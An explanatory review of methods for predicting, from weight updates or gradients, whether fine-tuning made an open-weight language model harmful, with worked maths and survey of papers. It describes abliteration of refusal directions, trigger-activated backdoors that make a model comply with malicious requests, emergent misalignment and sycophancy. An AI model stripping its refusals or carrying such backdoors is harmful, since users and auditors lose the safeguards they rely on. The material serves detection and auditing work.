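# Predicting how fine-tuning changed an open-weight model from its weights or gradients

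## What an auditor is given and what has to be predicted

An open-weight model is a neural network whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the network turns an input into an output. Anyone who downloads an open-weight language model can fine-tune it, which means training it further on new examples, and republish the result under a new name. Fine-tuning may improve the model's Portuguese, or it may stop the model from refusing dangerous requests. Researchers have begun to ask whether they can tell which by examining the weights, or the gradients (the slopes that training follows when it adjusts each weight), with far less work than testing the model's answers at length.

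The person asking is usually an auditor, such as a hosting platform, a safety institute, or a company about to build on somebody else's model. The auditor has an unknown fine-tuned model and the published base model it was made from. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, work with both sets of weights and none of the fine-tuning data. That data is usually unavailable. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 159,000 models on Hugging Face in which only 14% disclosed their training datasets, and a study of 1.82 million models in which 96% had at least one critical item of their description missing or wrong. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), which traced family trees among 1.86 million models, found that descriptions are getting shorter and relying more on templates and automatic text. Trusting even the stated name of the base model is therefore risky,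 because subtracting the wrong base gives a difference that no longer describes the fine-tuning.

### The weight update

Language models keep most of their weights in matrices. Each matrix W multiplies a vector of activations a, the intermediate numbers that the model computes on the way from input to output, and passes on the product Wa. The weight update is the fine-tuned matrix minus the base model's matrix:

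ΔW = W_fine-tuned − W_base

For the same incoming activations a, the fine-tuned layer's output differs from the base layer's by ΔW·a, where ΔW is the change in the layer's weights. This is exact for one layer but not for the whole model, because every later layer receives activations that the earlier changes have shifted.

In full fine-tuning, training may change every weight, and nothing limits the rank of the update (the number of independent directions in which it can act). Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, leaves the base weights frozen and learns two thin matrices instead. For a matrix with d_in inputs and d_out outputs, A has r rows and d_in columns, B has d_out rows and r columns, and

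ΔW = (α/r)BA

where r is a small number that the trainer picks and α is a fixed scaling constant. The update can then have rank r at most. Take a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and r = 16. The full update has 16,777,216 entries; A and B together have 131,072, or 128 times fewer. At two bytes per number that is 33.6 megabytes against 0.26. A model with 128 such matrices would need 4.3 gigabytes for its full update and about 34 megabytes for the LoRA adapter, which explains why people trade adapters so freely.

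The constant α is usually in a separate configuration file, and an auditor who forgets it gets the size of the update wrong, by a factor of two when α = 32 and r = 16. A and B are also not unique, because doubling every entry of B and halving every entry of A leaves their product unchanged. Comparisons between adapters should therefore use ΔW or quantities that depend only on ΔW.

### The behaviours to be predicted

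Harmful compliance is the simplest case. For example, the base model refuses to write a convincing phishing email in a bank's name, but the fine-tuned model writes it. Evaluators usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests a model complies with. They often phrase the requests as jailbreaks, which are designed to get around refusals.

Abliteration produces the same behaviour without any training. The editor looks for a direction v in the model's activations through which it refuses, typically by subtracting the average activation on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones. The editor then removes that direction from the matrices that could write it, replacing W with W − vvᵀW, where v has length one. The edited model can no longer refuse the request for the phishing email. In this plain form the update is −vvᵀW, which has rank one and is therefore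 unusually easy to recognise, though variants may be harder to recognise. Often the model's name already indicates the change. In late October 2026, the trending entries in Hugging Face's public model catalogue included a copy of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with "abliterated" in its name and about 27,000 downloads, and a Qwen derivative with "Uncensored" in its name and 1.73 million downloads.

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow bad data. A model fine-tuned only to write insecure code, without telling the user about the flaws, might afterwards suggest a dangerous dose of medicine to a person who says they are bored. An auditor who correctly guessed the training data would still not know which questions to ask. Sycophancy, such as agreeing with a user who insists that 7 × 8 is 54, is milder and probably more common.

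A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) gives the simple example of an adapter that outputs "HACKED" whenever the input contains the token "cf" (a token is the unit of text a model reads, a word or part of one). Zhong and Raghunathan examine a more worrying version, in which the model refuses malicious requests as a safe model would, but complies when the trigger is present.

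### Why not test every derivative?

The obvious alternative is to run each fine-tune on a good set of prompts and read the answers. The first obstacle is the number of fine-tunes. Hugging Face's catalogue listed 3,192,960 models in late October 2026, but that overstates the number of fine-tunes because it includes base models and copies that store the same weights in a smaller format. There seems to be no agreed count. Hugging Face's August 2026 report, quoted by Constellation Research, put the derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models at 151,448, with 180 to 210 new ones a day. Alibaba claims more than 300,000, according to Business Standard's *Alibaba's Qwen AI models cross 3 billion downloads, overtake Meta, Google*. *Adapters as Data* (Grävinghoff, Wehmeyer et al., 2026) mentions hundreds of thousands of adapters alone in public repositories.

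Ignoring the derivatives that nobody uses would still leave an auditor with about 44,000 repositories, and it would miss a derivative made for a small circle of malicious users. *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports from Hugging Face's summer figures that 1.5% of the 2.96 million model repositories account for 99.2% of downloads.

Suppose an evaluation samples five answers to each of 500 prompts. At 200 new Qwen derivatives a day, this means generating and grading half a million answers daily for one model family and one behaviour. A large platform could perhaps do this, but a university group could not.

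A larger testing budget would not solve the problem of triggers. If a trigger consists of three tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 1.25 × 10¹⁴ candidates, and an ordinary test set will contain none of them except by luck. Examining activations instead of answers has the same problem, because activations also come from particular inputs. Zhong and Raghunathan demonstrate this by applying principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, to the activations of a model with a planted trigger. The method separated triggered prompts from the rest when the sample contained 313 triggered harmful prompts, but failed when it contained ten. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger would have no triggered prompts to include. This is a good reason to look somewhere other than test inputs, though it does not by itself show that the trigger can be found from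 the weights.

Auditors sometimes cannot lawfully generate the outputs they need to check. *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari et al., 2026) studies image models that offenders have adapted to produce child sexual abuse material. Attempting to generate such material is illegal in the United States and some other jurisdictions, whatever the purpose, so an auditor cannot prompt the model and inspect its outputs. The paper therefore proposes a test that produces no images. It adds that reviewing outputs about bioweapons or hate speech, while lawful, is psychologically taxing for reviewers and requires expertise that may be scarce.

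A proxy is an easily computed quantity that stands in for a behavioural measurement that takes much more work. What it must do depends on which of these obstacles the auditor faces. If there are too many derivatives to test fully, the proxy only has to rank them sensibly, because a proper evaluation of the top-ranked ones will reveal its mistakes. When the trigger is unknown or the content is unlawful, the auditor mostly lacks that check, so the decision depends more on the proxy and its errors are harder to notice.

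### What each proxy needs

Proxies differ most in what the auditor must have in hand to compute them.

| Kind of proxy | What the auditor needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weights only | The base model and the fine-tune | Size of ΔW; its singular values, which give the strength of the update along each of its main directions |
| Weights plus reference fine-tunes | The above, and fine-tunes with known training objectives | Similarity of ΔW to the updates of fine-tunes trained to comply with harmful requests |
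| Gradients | The base model and example prompts with answers | How far a small step along ΔW would raise the probability of a harmful answer |
| A few forward passes | Both models and some inputs | Shift in internal activations on a fixed set of inputs |

A forward pass is a single run of the model from input to output. A gradient also requires a backward pass, which takes roughly twice as much compute as the forward pass. However, the auditor can compute the gradient once on the base model and reuse it for every model fine-tuned from that base.

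The boundaries in the table are not firm, because some methods need different inputs for setup and for use. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' detector reads only the weights of the adapter under examination, but to build it they had to assemble 400 benign and 100 backdoored adapters for each of three base models and fit a separate classifier for each model. Measuring alignment with a steering direction (a vector that makes a behaviour more or less likely when added to the activations) similarly requires running the base model to find the direction, after which each new fine-tune needs only arithmetic on its weights. Zhong and Raghunathan's method extracts directions from ΔW without any data, but detecting a trigger in use requires monitoring the model's activations while people use the model.

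Suriyakumar and colleagues propose a test that belongs in the table's last row. They feed random noise to the adapted image model (1,024 samples in their controlled experiments) and record its internal activations without decoding an image. A method can therefore avoid generating anything without being weights-only, though both properties appeal to auditors for similar reasons.

### Three tasks, and how to score them

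"Detecting harmful fine-tunes", a phrase often used in this field's papers, can mean three different things. The first is identifying the training objective, such as whether someone trained the model on harmful answers or planted a backdoor in it. The second is ranking fine-tunes by severity. The third and most demanding is predicting a behavioural rate, for example that a fine-tune will comply with 40% of a given set of harmful requests.

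Success at one does not imply success at the others. Suriyakumar and colleagues label an adapter by whether its maker trained it directly on data from the harmful category, because they think capability depends on how people use an adapter, not just on the adapter itself. The labels "benign" and "poisoned" in Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' work likewise describe how an adapter was made. Under such labels, an adapter would count as positive even if harmful training barely changed the model, and as negative even if a harmless-looking dataset happened to erode the model's refusals.

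Five invented fine-tunes of one base model show how the usual measures of success relate to the tasks.

| Fine-tune | Training answers | Proxy score | Measured harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recipes | 0.1 | 2% |
| 2 | Arithmetic | 0.2 | 4% |
| 3 | Harmful instructions | 0.9 | 30% |
| 4 | Harmful instructions | 0.6 | 45% |
| 5 | Harmful instructions | 0.5 | 80% |

The standard measure for identifying the objective is AUROC, the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. The three positives and two negatives here form six pairs, and the harmful fine-tune scores higher in all six, so the AUROC is 1.0. Guessing would give 0.5. If fine-tune 2 had scored 0.55, it would have ranked above fine-tune 5, and the AUROC would have dropped to 5/6, or about 0.83.

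AUROC does not depend on how rare the positives are. If ten of 1,000 derivatives are harmful, a threshold that catches all ten and flags 5% of the rest leaves the auditor with about 60 models to test, 50 of them harmless. That is fine for triage but bad for automatic removal.

For ranking by severity, one compares two orderings with a rank correlation. The usual one, Spearman's ρ, is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1))

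where n is the number of fine-tunes and d is the difference between a fine-tune's position by score and its position by measured behaviour. It runs from −1 (reversed order) to 1 (same order). In the example fine-tunes 3 and 5 are each two places out and the others are in their right places, so Σd² = 8 and ρ = 0.6. That sounds respectable, but it comes entirely from the gap between harmless and harmful models. Among the three harmful ones the order is exactly backwards, and an auditor who worked down the list would begin with the mildest. Five cases are also very few: of the 120 possible orderings of five items, 21 reach 0.6 or more by chance.

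To predict a rate, an auditor has to fit the scores to fine-tunes whose rates are known. Without that fit, a score of 0.5 could mean 8% compliance or 80%, even if the scores rank the fine-tunes perfectly (ρ = 1). The fit is specific to the prompts and grading method used, and it may not carry over to another base model.

None of these measures shows why a score is high. Suppose fine-tune 3 ran for ten times as many steps as the others. Longer training tends to produce a larger update, which may have raised its score. Testing this requires a matched control, a fine-tune that differs from another only in the factor under test. The control for fine-tune 3 would have the same prompts, rank, learning rate and number of steps, but with refusals in place of the harmful answers. If the control scores 0.85, the harmful content accounts for only 0.05 of fine-tune 3's 0.9. If it scores 0.1, the proxy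 is responding to something about the content.

Suriyakumar and colleagues distinguish the signal that comes from harmful content from two others that can be mistaken for it: artefacts of training, such as rank or learning rate, and peculiarities of the dataset. They varied the training settings at random across 1,000 adapters per class and tested their classifiers on held-out datasets. Even so, a classifier that used only compressed raw weights beat their own method on some of the image models, which they attribute to the classifier recognising datasets. Randomising the settings breaks the link between harmful content and training artefacts on average over many adapters, but it does not remove the differences in subject, style and source between harmful and harmless datasets. A control with the same prompts and different answers largely removes those differences.

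## Why an inner product with the update might predict behaviour

Many of the proxies in this field take the inner product of the weight update and something else, such as a gradient or a steering direction. An inner product multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. Calculus gives a reason why such a simple operation could, under certain conditions, reveal whether a model will write phishing emails.

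### The first-order expansion

For a prompt with an undesired answer (the phishing email) and a desired one (a refusal), the behaviour margin M is the log-probability of the undesired answer minus that of the desired answer. At M = −4 the refusal is about 55 times as likely as the email, and at M = 0 the two are equally likely. M changes smoothly as the weights change, so it has a gradient, whereas a compliance rate jumps whenever an answer flips from refusal to compliance.

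Write θ for all the base model's weights in one long vector and Δ for the weight update in the same order. Then

M(θ + Δ) = M(θ) + ∇M(θ)·Δ + ½ΔᵀHΔ + …

Here ∇M(θ) is the gradient at the base model, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. The proxy keeps the inner product ∇M(θ)·Δ and drops the terms after it. If the margin starts at −4 and the inner product is 3, the predicted margin is −1, so the fine-tuned model would still be more likely to refuse, but only by a factor of 2.7. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) uses the same expansion, with a training loss in place of M, to score how much individual training examples damage safety.

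Computing M(θ) requires the right base model and a run on the prompt, but an auditor who only wants to rank fine-tunes of one base can ignore this term because it is the same for all of them. Using the inner product assumes that the gradient at the base model stays roughly right between the base and fine-tuned weights. The inner product also concerns one prompt and two fixed answers, so it may miss a model that learns to comply in quite different words. Dropping the remainder assumes that the update is small. Doubling Δ doubles the first-order term and quadruples the second-order one, so the approximation should eventually fail, but the auditor can't tell from the expansion at what size.

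Subtracting one answer's log-probability from another's removes the part of the gradient that both answers share. Chang, Mucsányi and Oh (2026), in *Dynamics Reveals Structure*, took 410 factual prompts and their negations, such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of France is not", and computed the gradient of the same answer's log-probability after each. The cosine of the two gradients (their inner product divided by both lengths, which is 1 for the same direction and −1 for opposite ones) averaged 0.85 on Qwen3-4B and 0.62 on OLMo-3-7B, whereas the gradients would point in opposite directions if small updates respected logic. An update that makes "Paris" likelier after the first prompt will therefore tend to make it likelier after the second. A margin has one prompt and two answers, rather than two prompts and one answer, but much of a single answer's gradient probably still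 has little to do with the distinction of interest.

### From a gradient to a steering direction

For one matrix W and one token, the gradient has a simple form. If x is the matrix's input, y = Wx its output and g the gradient of M with respect to y, then the gradient with respect to W is gxᵀ, and its inner product with the update is

⟨gxᵀ, ΔW⟩ = gᵀΔW x

The inner product of g with the output shift ΔW x gives the first-order change in the margin at one token and one matrix. Summing these over all tokens and matrices gives the full first-order term.

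A steering-based proxy replaces g with a fixed steering direction v, so it measures the update's push along v, vᵀΔW x. This should predict behaviour to the extent that v resembles g, which varies across prompts and tokens. A weights-only proxy also drops x, leaving the row vector vᵀΔW. This has one entry per input coordinate, and the auditor can summarise it by its Euclidean norm.

Dropping x loses a lot of information. Suppose activations have only two coordinates, v is (1, 0), and ΔW is zero except for a 1 in the top left corner.

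| Input x | Shift ΔW x | Push vᵀΔW x |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | −1 |

By its weights, this update is perfectly aligned with v, because it writes only along v. But if v is a direction of compliance, the fine-tuned model is more compliant on the first input, unchanged on the second, and more inclined to refuse on the third. Flipping the sign of ΔW would reverse these effects, but the length of vᵀΔW would still be 1.

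A rank-one update has the form ΔW = baᵀ, so its push along v is (vᵀb)(aᵀx). *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), a study of image generators, describes a rank-one LoRA as a steering vector whose weight depends on the input. The auditor can read b, the direction of the shift, and a, the input pattern that sets its strength, from the weights, but needs inputs to learn how often that pattern occurs. In a backdoored model, aᵀx might be near zero on ordinary text and large only when the trigger is present. The length of vᵀΔW would still reflect this push, which makes weights-only proxies attractive for finding hidden triggers, but a push that no real input activates would score just as high. For plain abliteration, the push is −vᵀWx, which cancels exactly what the original matrix would have written along v, so the edit has the largest effect on inputs that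 the base model was most likely to refuse.

The example exaggerates because its inputs balance around zero, and real activations may not. If real activations share a common component, the average push may be a fair summary. *First-Order Steering* (2026), which turns LoRA adapters into steering vectors, removes the dependence on x by averaging the linearised shifts over a sample of activations. This gives the single vector that best fits those shifts for each behaviour. An auditor could similarly collect activations from the base model once and reuse them for every fine-tune.

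Because earlier layers have changed too, the matrix really receives x + Δx, and its output changes by

ΔW x + WΔx + ΔWΔx

*Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) measured these parts in a representative layer during reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Most of the change in the layer's output came from WΔx, the accumulated effect of small adjustments in earlier layers, while the product of the two changes stayed small. A proxy based on one layer's ΔW may therefore miss most of the change in that layer's output. The full gradient avoids this, to first order, because g at each layer includes the effect of that layer's output on everything downstream.

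### What steering and fine-tuning can both express

*Why Steering Works* (2026) points out that adding a steering vector to a layer's output is the same as changing the layer's bias, the constant it adds for every input. A weight update usually shifts the output differently for different inputs, so there is little reason to look for a fixed v in ΔW unless a constant shift can imitate fine-tuning reasonably well.

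Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, worked out how far the imitation can go. They start with the feed-forward part of a transformer layer (its MLP), which in most current language models computes

GLU(h) = W_d(φ(W_g h) ⊙ W_u h)

where h is the input, φ is a nonlinear function and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Call the product inside the brackets m. A small change to the three weight matrices changes the output by approximately

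ΔW_d m + W_d[(φ′(W_g h) ⊙ W_u h) ⊙ ΔW_g h + φ(W_g h) ⊙ ΔW_u h]

Steering the input by Δh gives the same expression in the square brackets, with W_gΔh in place of ΔW_g h and W_uΔh in place of ΔW_u h, but no term corresponding to ΔW_d m. Steering after the MLP can supply that term. Adila and colleagues steer later still, at the end of the whole layer, after the model has added the MLP's output to the running total of activations that bypasses it (the skip connection), so their adapter can also imitate changes to attention. In a Llama 3.2 model, the MLP's output had only 40–70% of the magnitude of the full layer's output.

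Adapters placed at the end of every layer came within 0.2 to 0.9 points of full fine-tuning on average, across four models of one to eight billion parameters and six reasoning and reading benchmarks. "Steering" here includes adapters that compute a different shift for each input. The version closest to an ordinary steering vector, with one fixed trained vector per layer, averaged 1.7 to 4.7 points below full fine-tuning, and its worst results were much lower. On ListOps, a test of long nested calculations, Qwen3-4B scored 11.8 points below full fine-tuning with the fixed vectors and 3.1 points below with the input-dependent adapter.

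Constant shifts come fairly close to what fine-tuning achieves, which gives an auditor some reason to think a fixed direction can usefully summarise an update. But Adila and colleagues trained their vectors for each task and measured accuracy rather than refusals, so an auditor who takes v from elsewhere has less reason to expect a match.

They also prove that the two methods differ even when steering may depend linearly on the activations. Suppose that a layer outputs x + F(x), where x arrives by the skip connection and F(x) is max(x, 0). The output is 4 for x = 2 and −2 for x = −2. Doubling the weight on F gives 6 and −2, so only the output for the positive input changes. Steering after the addition cannot separate F(x) from x, so it can only scale their sum. Multiplying by 1.5 also gives 6 for the first input, but it turns the second output into −3. Backdoors depend on changing behaviour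 for some inputs and not others, so a steering direction is probably a worse guide to them than to a general shift in tone or compliance.

Conversely, *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) shows that if a model behaves linearly near an activation, a method that steers its features is equivalent to a LoRA-style change to the downstream weights. However, that change depends on the input, whereas a stored adapter is the same for all inputs.

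### Raw products, cosines and chance

The raw inner product predicts the change in the margin, so it should grow with the size of the update. The cosine divides out the lengths and compares only directions, so the two measures can rank updates differently. If the gradient has length 10, an update of length 0.5 with a cosine of 0.02 has an inner product of 0.1, while an update of length 20 with a cosine of 0.005 has an inner product of 1. The raw product is suited to predicting severity, provided the updates are small enough for the linear approximation. The cosine is suited to identifying what somebody trained a model to do, because a longer training run doesn't raise it merely by making the update bigger.

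In a space with many dimensions, a cosine can be far larger than chance and still look negligible, as many in these experiments do. The squared cosines between a random direction and the d coordinate axes add up to 1, so by symmetry each averages 1/d. The cosine of two random vectors therefore has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√d. At d = 5,120, the width of the activations in several mid-sized language models, the standard deviation is 0.014, so a cosine of 0.07 is five standard deviations from zero. For the whole weight vector of a model with ten billion parameters, the standard deviation is about 0.00001. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found cosines of 0.0028 to 0.0037 between real updates and a margin gradient, which are hundreds of times larger than that.

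Beating chance is weak evidence, though, because trained updates aren't random vectors. If the updates and v all lay in a common subspace of 100 dimensions, random vectors in it would have a typical cosine of 0.1, and most fine-tunes would look remarkable by the 0.014 standard. An auditor who computes 400 independent random cosines should also expect about one to lie beyond three standard deviations. Matched controls are therefore a much better comparison than random vectors.

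A large cosine may also mean little for behaviour. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compared steering vectors found with different kinds of hint in the prompt. On Qwen-3.5 9B their cosines ranged from 0.30 to 0.64, against a chance level of at most 0.02, yet steering with them had no effect on behaviour. A small cosine, meanwhile, can be informative. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) compared the gradients of training examples with the direction from an aligned model back to its pretrained version, and found cosines of about 0.006 even where there were significant correlations. Restricting the comparison to the weights that alignment training had changed most raised the cosine in one matrix from 0.029 to 0.119, but the correlation fell from 0.50 to 0.41.

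An update with a cosine near zero may still be harmful. In the image-generator study, fitted steering vectors raised a model's image-quality score by 1.4 points. Random vectors of the same lengths, which have almost no component along the fitted ones, lowered it by 4.7 points.

### How large an update can be

Chang and colleagues tested the linear approximation on Qwen3-4B. For each of 100 factual prompts, they computed the gradient of the correct answer's logit (its score before the model converts scores into probabilities) with respect to layer 10's weights. They then moved those weights a set distance along the gradient and compared the actual change in the logit with the predicted change. A slope of 1 means the actual changes matched the predictions in size, and R² is the share of the variation between prompts that the predictions explained.

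| Distance moved | Slope | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.97 | above 0.99 |
| 0.0001 | 1.00 | above 0.99 |
| 0.001 | 0.99 | above 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.19 |

The approximation was excellent up to 0.001, good at 0.01 and nearly useless at 0.1. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) also reports small errors for the linear approximation on two tasks. The errors were smaller for models with 13 and 34 billion parameters than for models with seven and eight billion, so larger models don't seem to be less linear as a rule.

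Real updates may well be longer than 0.1. If fine-tuning changes every entry of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix by only 0.0001, that matrix's update already has length 0.41. The lengths aren't directly comparable, because Chang and colleagues moved straight up the gradient, where the logit changes fastest, while most of a real update points elsewhere and may hardly affect that logit. They also changed only one layer in one step, while a real fine-tune changes many layers over hundreds or thousands of steps, and the gradient shifts along the way. The experiment shows that the approximation can hold and can break abruptly. It doesn't show how long an update can be in general before the approximation fails, so an auditor has to check it on fine-tunes whose behaviour is already known.

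A proxy that only has to rank can still work when the approximation fails. If every margin rose by a fifth of the predicted amount, the ranking would be perfect. The R² of 0.19 at 0.1 is therefore more worrying than the slope.

### Curvature and the fourth-power argument

In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) try to explain why fine-tuning on harmless data, such as maths problems, can erode refusals. They argue that first-order reasoning fails systematically and in a dangerous direction.

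They measure safety by the average log-probability that a model gives to a reference set of good answers, and assume that the base model is already optimal by this measure. At an optimum the gradient is zero, so the first-order term vanishes for every possible update, and an inner product with this gradient would predict no damage at all. The leading term is quadratic:

damage ≈ ½ΔᵀFΔ

F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how quickly the model's answers change as the weights move in each direction. The margin M generally doesn't have this problem, because the slope between two particular answers can be nonzero even when the model is optimal on average.

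If only a few directions in F are sensitive, high dimension seems to offer protection. A random update in a billion dimensions has on average a ten-millionth of its squared length in any given subspace of 100 dimensions. Springer and colleagues reply that training doesn't move at random. They state three conditions for trouble:

- The sensitivity of the safety behaviour is concentrated in a few directions of F.
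- The first step of fine-tuning has almost no component in those directions.
- The curvature of the fine-tuning loss bends the path towards them.

A model with two weights, a for the new task and s for safety, shows the mechanism. The fine-tuning loss is −a − c·a·s, and training starts at a = s = 0. The first step changes only a, so inspecting it would reveal no problem. After training time t, a has grown to roughly t, so the loss gradient on s has magnitude about ct, and s has drifted to about ct²/2. If the damage to safety is ½λs², it is then about λc²t⁴/8. Doubling the training time multiplies the damage by sixteen, which would look like a sudden collapse after a period of little change. The general claim is that, under the three conditions, damage grows at least in proportion to t⁴ early in training.

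That general bound doesn't quite follow from the proof as written. The lower bound on damage subtracts a remainder of order t³, which is larger than a t⁴ term when t is small. The toy model doesn't have this problem because its damage is exactly quadratic in s. The assumption of optimality is also strong, though an appendix replaces it with a weaker local condition. More importantly, Springer and colleagues measured neither the curvature condition nor the growth of damage over training time. Their experiments support the first condition, a concentrated F, but don't show how often real fine-tuning meets the third.

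Even if the argument is right, it mainly undermines forecasts of damage from the first training step. An auditor usually has the finished update, which already contains the drift. In the toy model, the update's component along s is ct²/2, not zero. The remaining risk is that the sensitive directions rotated during training, which would make directions computed on the base model out of date.

Springer and colleagues also tried a proxy of this kind. Their overlap score is ΔᵀFΔ, where Δ is a randomly compressed copy of each ΔW and F is computed from 100 safe answers. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets and had another model grade the answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. With full fine-tuning, bad medical advice, risky financial advice and openly harmful data produced clearly higher overlap than ordinary datasets. The score did not flag a set of 100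 ordinary instructions that earlier researchers had picked because training on it breaks safety, even though this set raised Llama's harmfulness from 1.11 to 3.70. Maths problems were benign and had low overlap, yet they raised Qwen's harmfulness from 1.24 to 3.42, not far below the 3.98 that openly harmful data produced. The score therefore separated kinds of training data better than it predicted harmfulness. Doubling the size of an update also quadruples the score, so part of the separation may reflect how far each fine-tune moved the weights.

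The score showed no clear relation to harmfulness with LoRA adapters. Springer and colleagues suspect that LoRA introduces new dominant directions that the base model's F doesn't cover, or that the score also needs the curvature of the fine-tuning loss, which currently takes too much compute to calculate. This is a serious gap for auditors, since adapters make up so much of what people share.

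## Comparing an update with reference fine-tunes

Auditors can also get directions in weight space by fine-tuning the model themselves. To recognise harmful fine-tunes, an auditor can train a few, keep their weight updates, and check whether an unknown update resembles them. This takes more preparation than computing a gradient, but each reference update comes from a whole training run, so it includes the later drift that a gradient at the base model misses.

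### From task vectors to contrastive weight directions

The approach grew out of model editing. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022), Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues treated the whole weight update as one long vector, called a task vector, and changed models' behaviour by adding and subtracting such vectors. In one experiment they fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on highly toxic online comments, which raised the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 57%. Subtracting the update from the original model instead lowered the share to 0.8%, and the model predicted ordinary text almost as well as before. Adding a random vector of the same length left the share at 4.8%, so the effect came from the update's direction and not just its length.

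The subtraction experiment shows that one direction affects toxicity, but not that every toxic fine-tune moves along it, which matters for reading a behaviour from an update. Ilharco and colleagues' comparison of task vectors for eight image tasks is more relevant to an auditor. Most pairs were nearly orthogonal, and the largest cosines were between similar tasks, such as reading handwritten digits and reading house numbers. *Domain Arithmetic* (2026) similarly reports that robotics model updates for the same task aligned strongly even when the robot's surroundings differed. The direction of a task vector also settled early in training, so an auditor may not have to train references for long.

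A plain task vector contains much that has nothing to do with the behaviour of interest. A model fine-tuned on toxic comments also learns that comments are short and informal. Fierro and Roger, in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* (2025), remove much of this by making two small fine-tunes, one trained towards a behaviour and one towards its opposite, and subtracting:

w = (θ₊ − θ_base) − (θ₋ − θ_base) = θ₊ − θ₋

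Subtracting the update of the opposite fine-tune from the update of the fine-tune towards the behaviour gives a contrastive weight direction, w. Suppose the fine-tune towards the behaviour has the update c + b and its opposite has c − b, where c is what both learned about format and topic, b is the behaviour, and c and b are orthogonal and equally long. Then w = 2b. A harmless fine-tune that learned only format and topic, with an update of 3c, has a cosine of 0.71 with c + b and zero with w. The cosine with w also has a sign, unlike the length of vᵀΔW, so it can distinguish training towards a behaviour from training against it.

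Fierro and Roger mainly use these directions to edit models, for example to reduce sycophancy. They also built an "evil" direction and found that its similarity to a fine-tune's update could help detect emergent misalignment. In principle, this comparison could reveal a tendency that the evaluation prompts did not elicit. They call the evidence preliminary and doubt that a single such number would be enough to act on.

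### Why updates with the same purpose can look unrelated

Two LoRA fine-tunes of the same base model on the same data can produce almost orthogonal updates. In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on maths solutions with two random seeds. The cosine between the two updates was 0.07 at their lowest learning rate and 0.36 at their highest. Yet averaging the updates gave a model with practically the same loss, so the two runs seem to have reached the same solution.

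The cause is the way LoRA training starts. B is zero and A contains random numbers. If G is the gradient of the training loss with respect to a matrix, the first small step of plain gradient descent makes B proportional to −GAᵀ, and so

ΔW ∝ −GAᵀA

When r is small, AᵀA is roughly a projection onto r random input directions. Two runs with the same G but different A therefore project the gradient onto different random directions. The expected cosine between their updates is about r/d_in, or 0.002 for r = 8 and 4,096 inputs. Only the input side is random, because both updates have G on the left. Consistent with this, Nikolich and colleagues found that across seeds, the updates' main output directions had a cosine of 0.99 and their main input directions 0.07.

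*Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026), a study of models that predict brain activity, found a cosine of 0.026 between seeds whose adapters computed nearly the same function, and recommends comparing activations instead of weights. This seems too pessimistic for auditing, because an auditor can average several references. If every pair of updates with the same purpose has cosine c, the cosine between a new update and the mean of K references is

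c√K / √(1 + (K − 1)c)

When c = 0.07, comparing the update with one reference gives 0.07, and comparing it with the average of sixteen gives 0.20. Averaging cancels much of the randomness from A and keeps what the references share.

Some of what fine-tunes share is unrelated to their purpose, however. *Mostly Reading* (2026) compared 150 adapters trained on different documents (11,175 pairs). The mean cosine was 0.0066 with a standard deviation of 0.0012, while cosines between random updates of the same shape would have a standard deviation of about 0.00002. Every pair was far above chance, but document similarity explained only 1.5% of the variation in adapter overlap. An auditor should therefore expect a harmless fine-tune to have a positive cosine with a harmful reference, and should check whether the fine-tune being audited is more similar to the harmful reference than to a harmless one.

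References are also specific to a base model. In *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry*, Kawamoto, Watanabe and Kera (2026) argue that independent runs on the same base model and task should have a positive average cosine similarity because they start with the same gradient. Their proof covers a simplified form of training, not the final weights of a real run. For separately pretrained models, they derive cosines that concentrate near zero, because the models' internal coordinates have no common orientation. In experiments with seven image models, these similarities could be used to reliably identify an adapter's base model. An auditor therefore has to make new references for every base model, but can also use them to check whether the stated base model is plausible.

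### Do harmful updates occupy a place of their own?

In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) question whether safety has its own region in weight space. They compared three updates for each of five Llama and Qwen models with one to seven billion parameters. The alignment update is the difference between the pretrained model and its aligned version. The harmful update comes from fully fine-tuning the aligned version on 4,000 unsafe answers, and the useful update comes from fully fine-tuning it on 20,000 maths problems.

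For each update matrix they take the main output directions, just enough of them to account for a chosen share of the update's squared size. If Q₁ and Q₂ hold k₁ and k₂ such directions from two updates, the overlap is

‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

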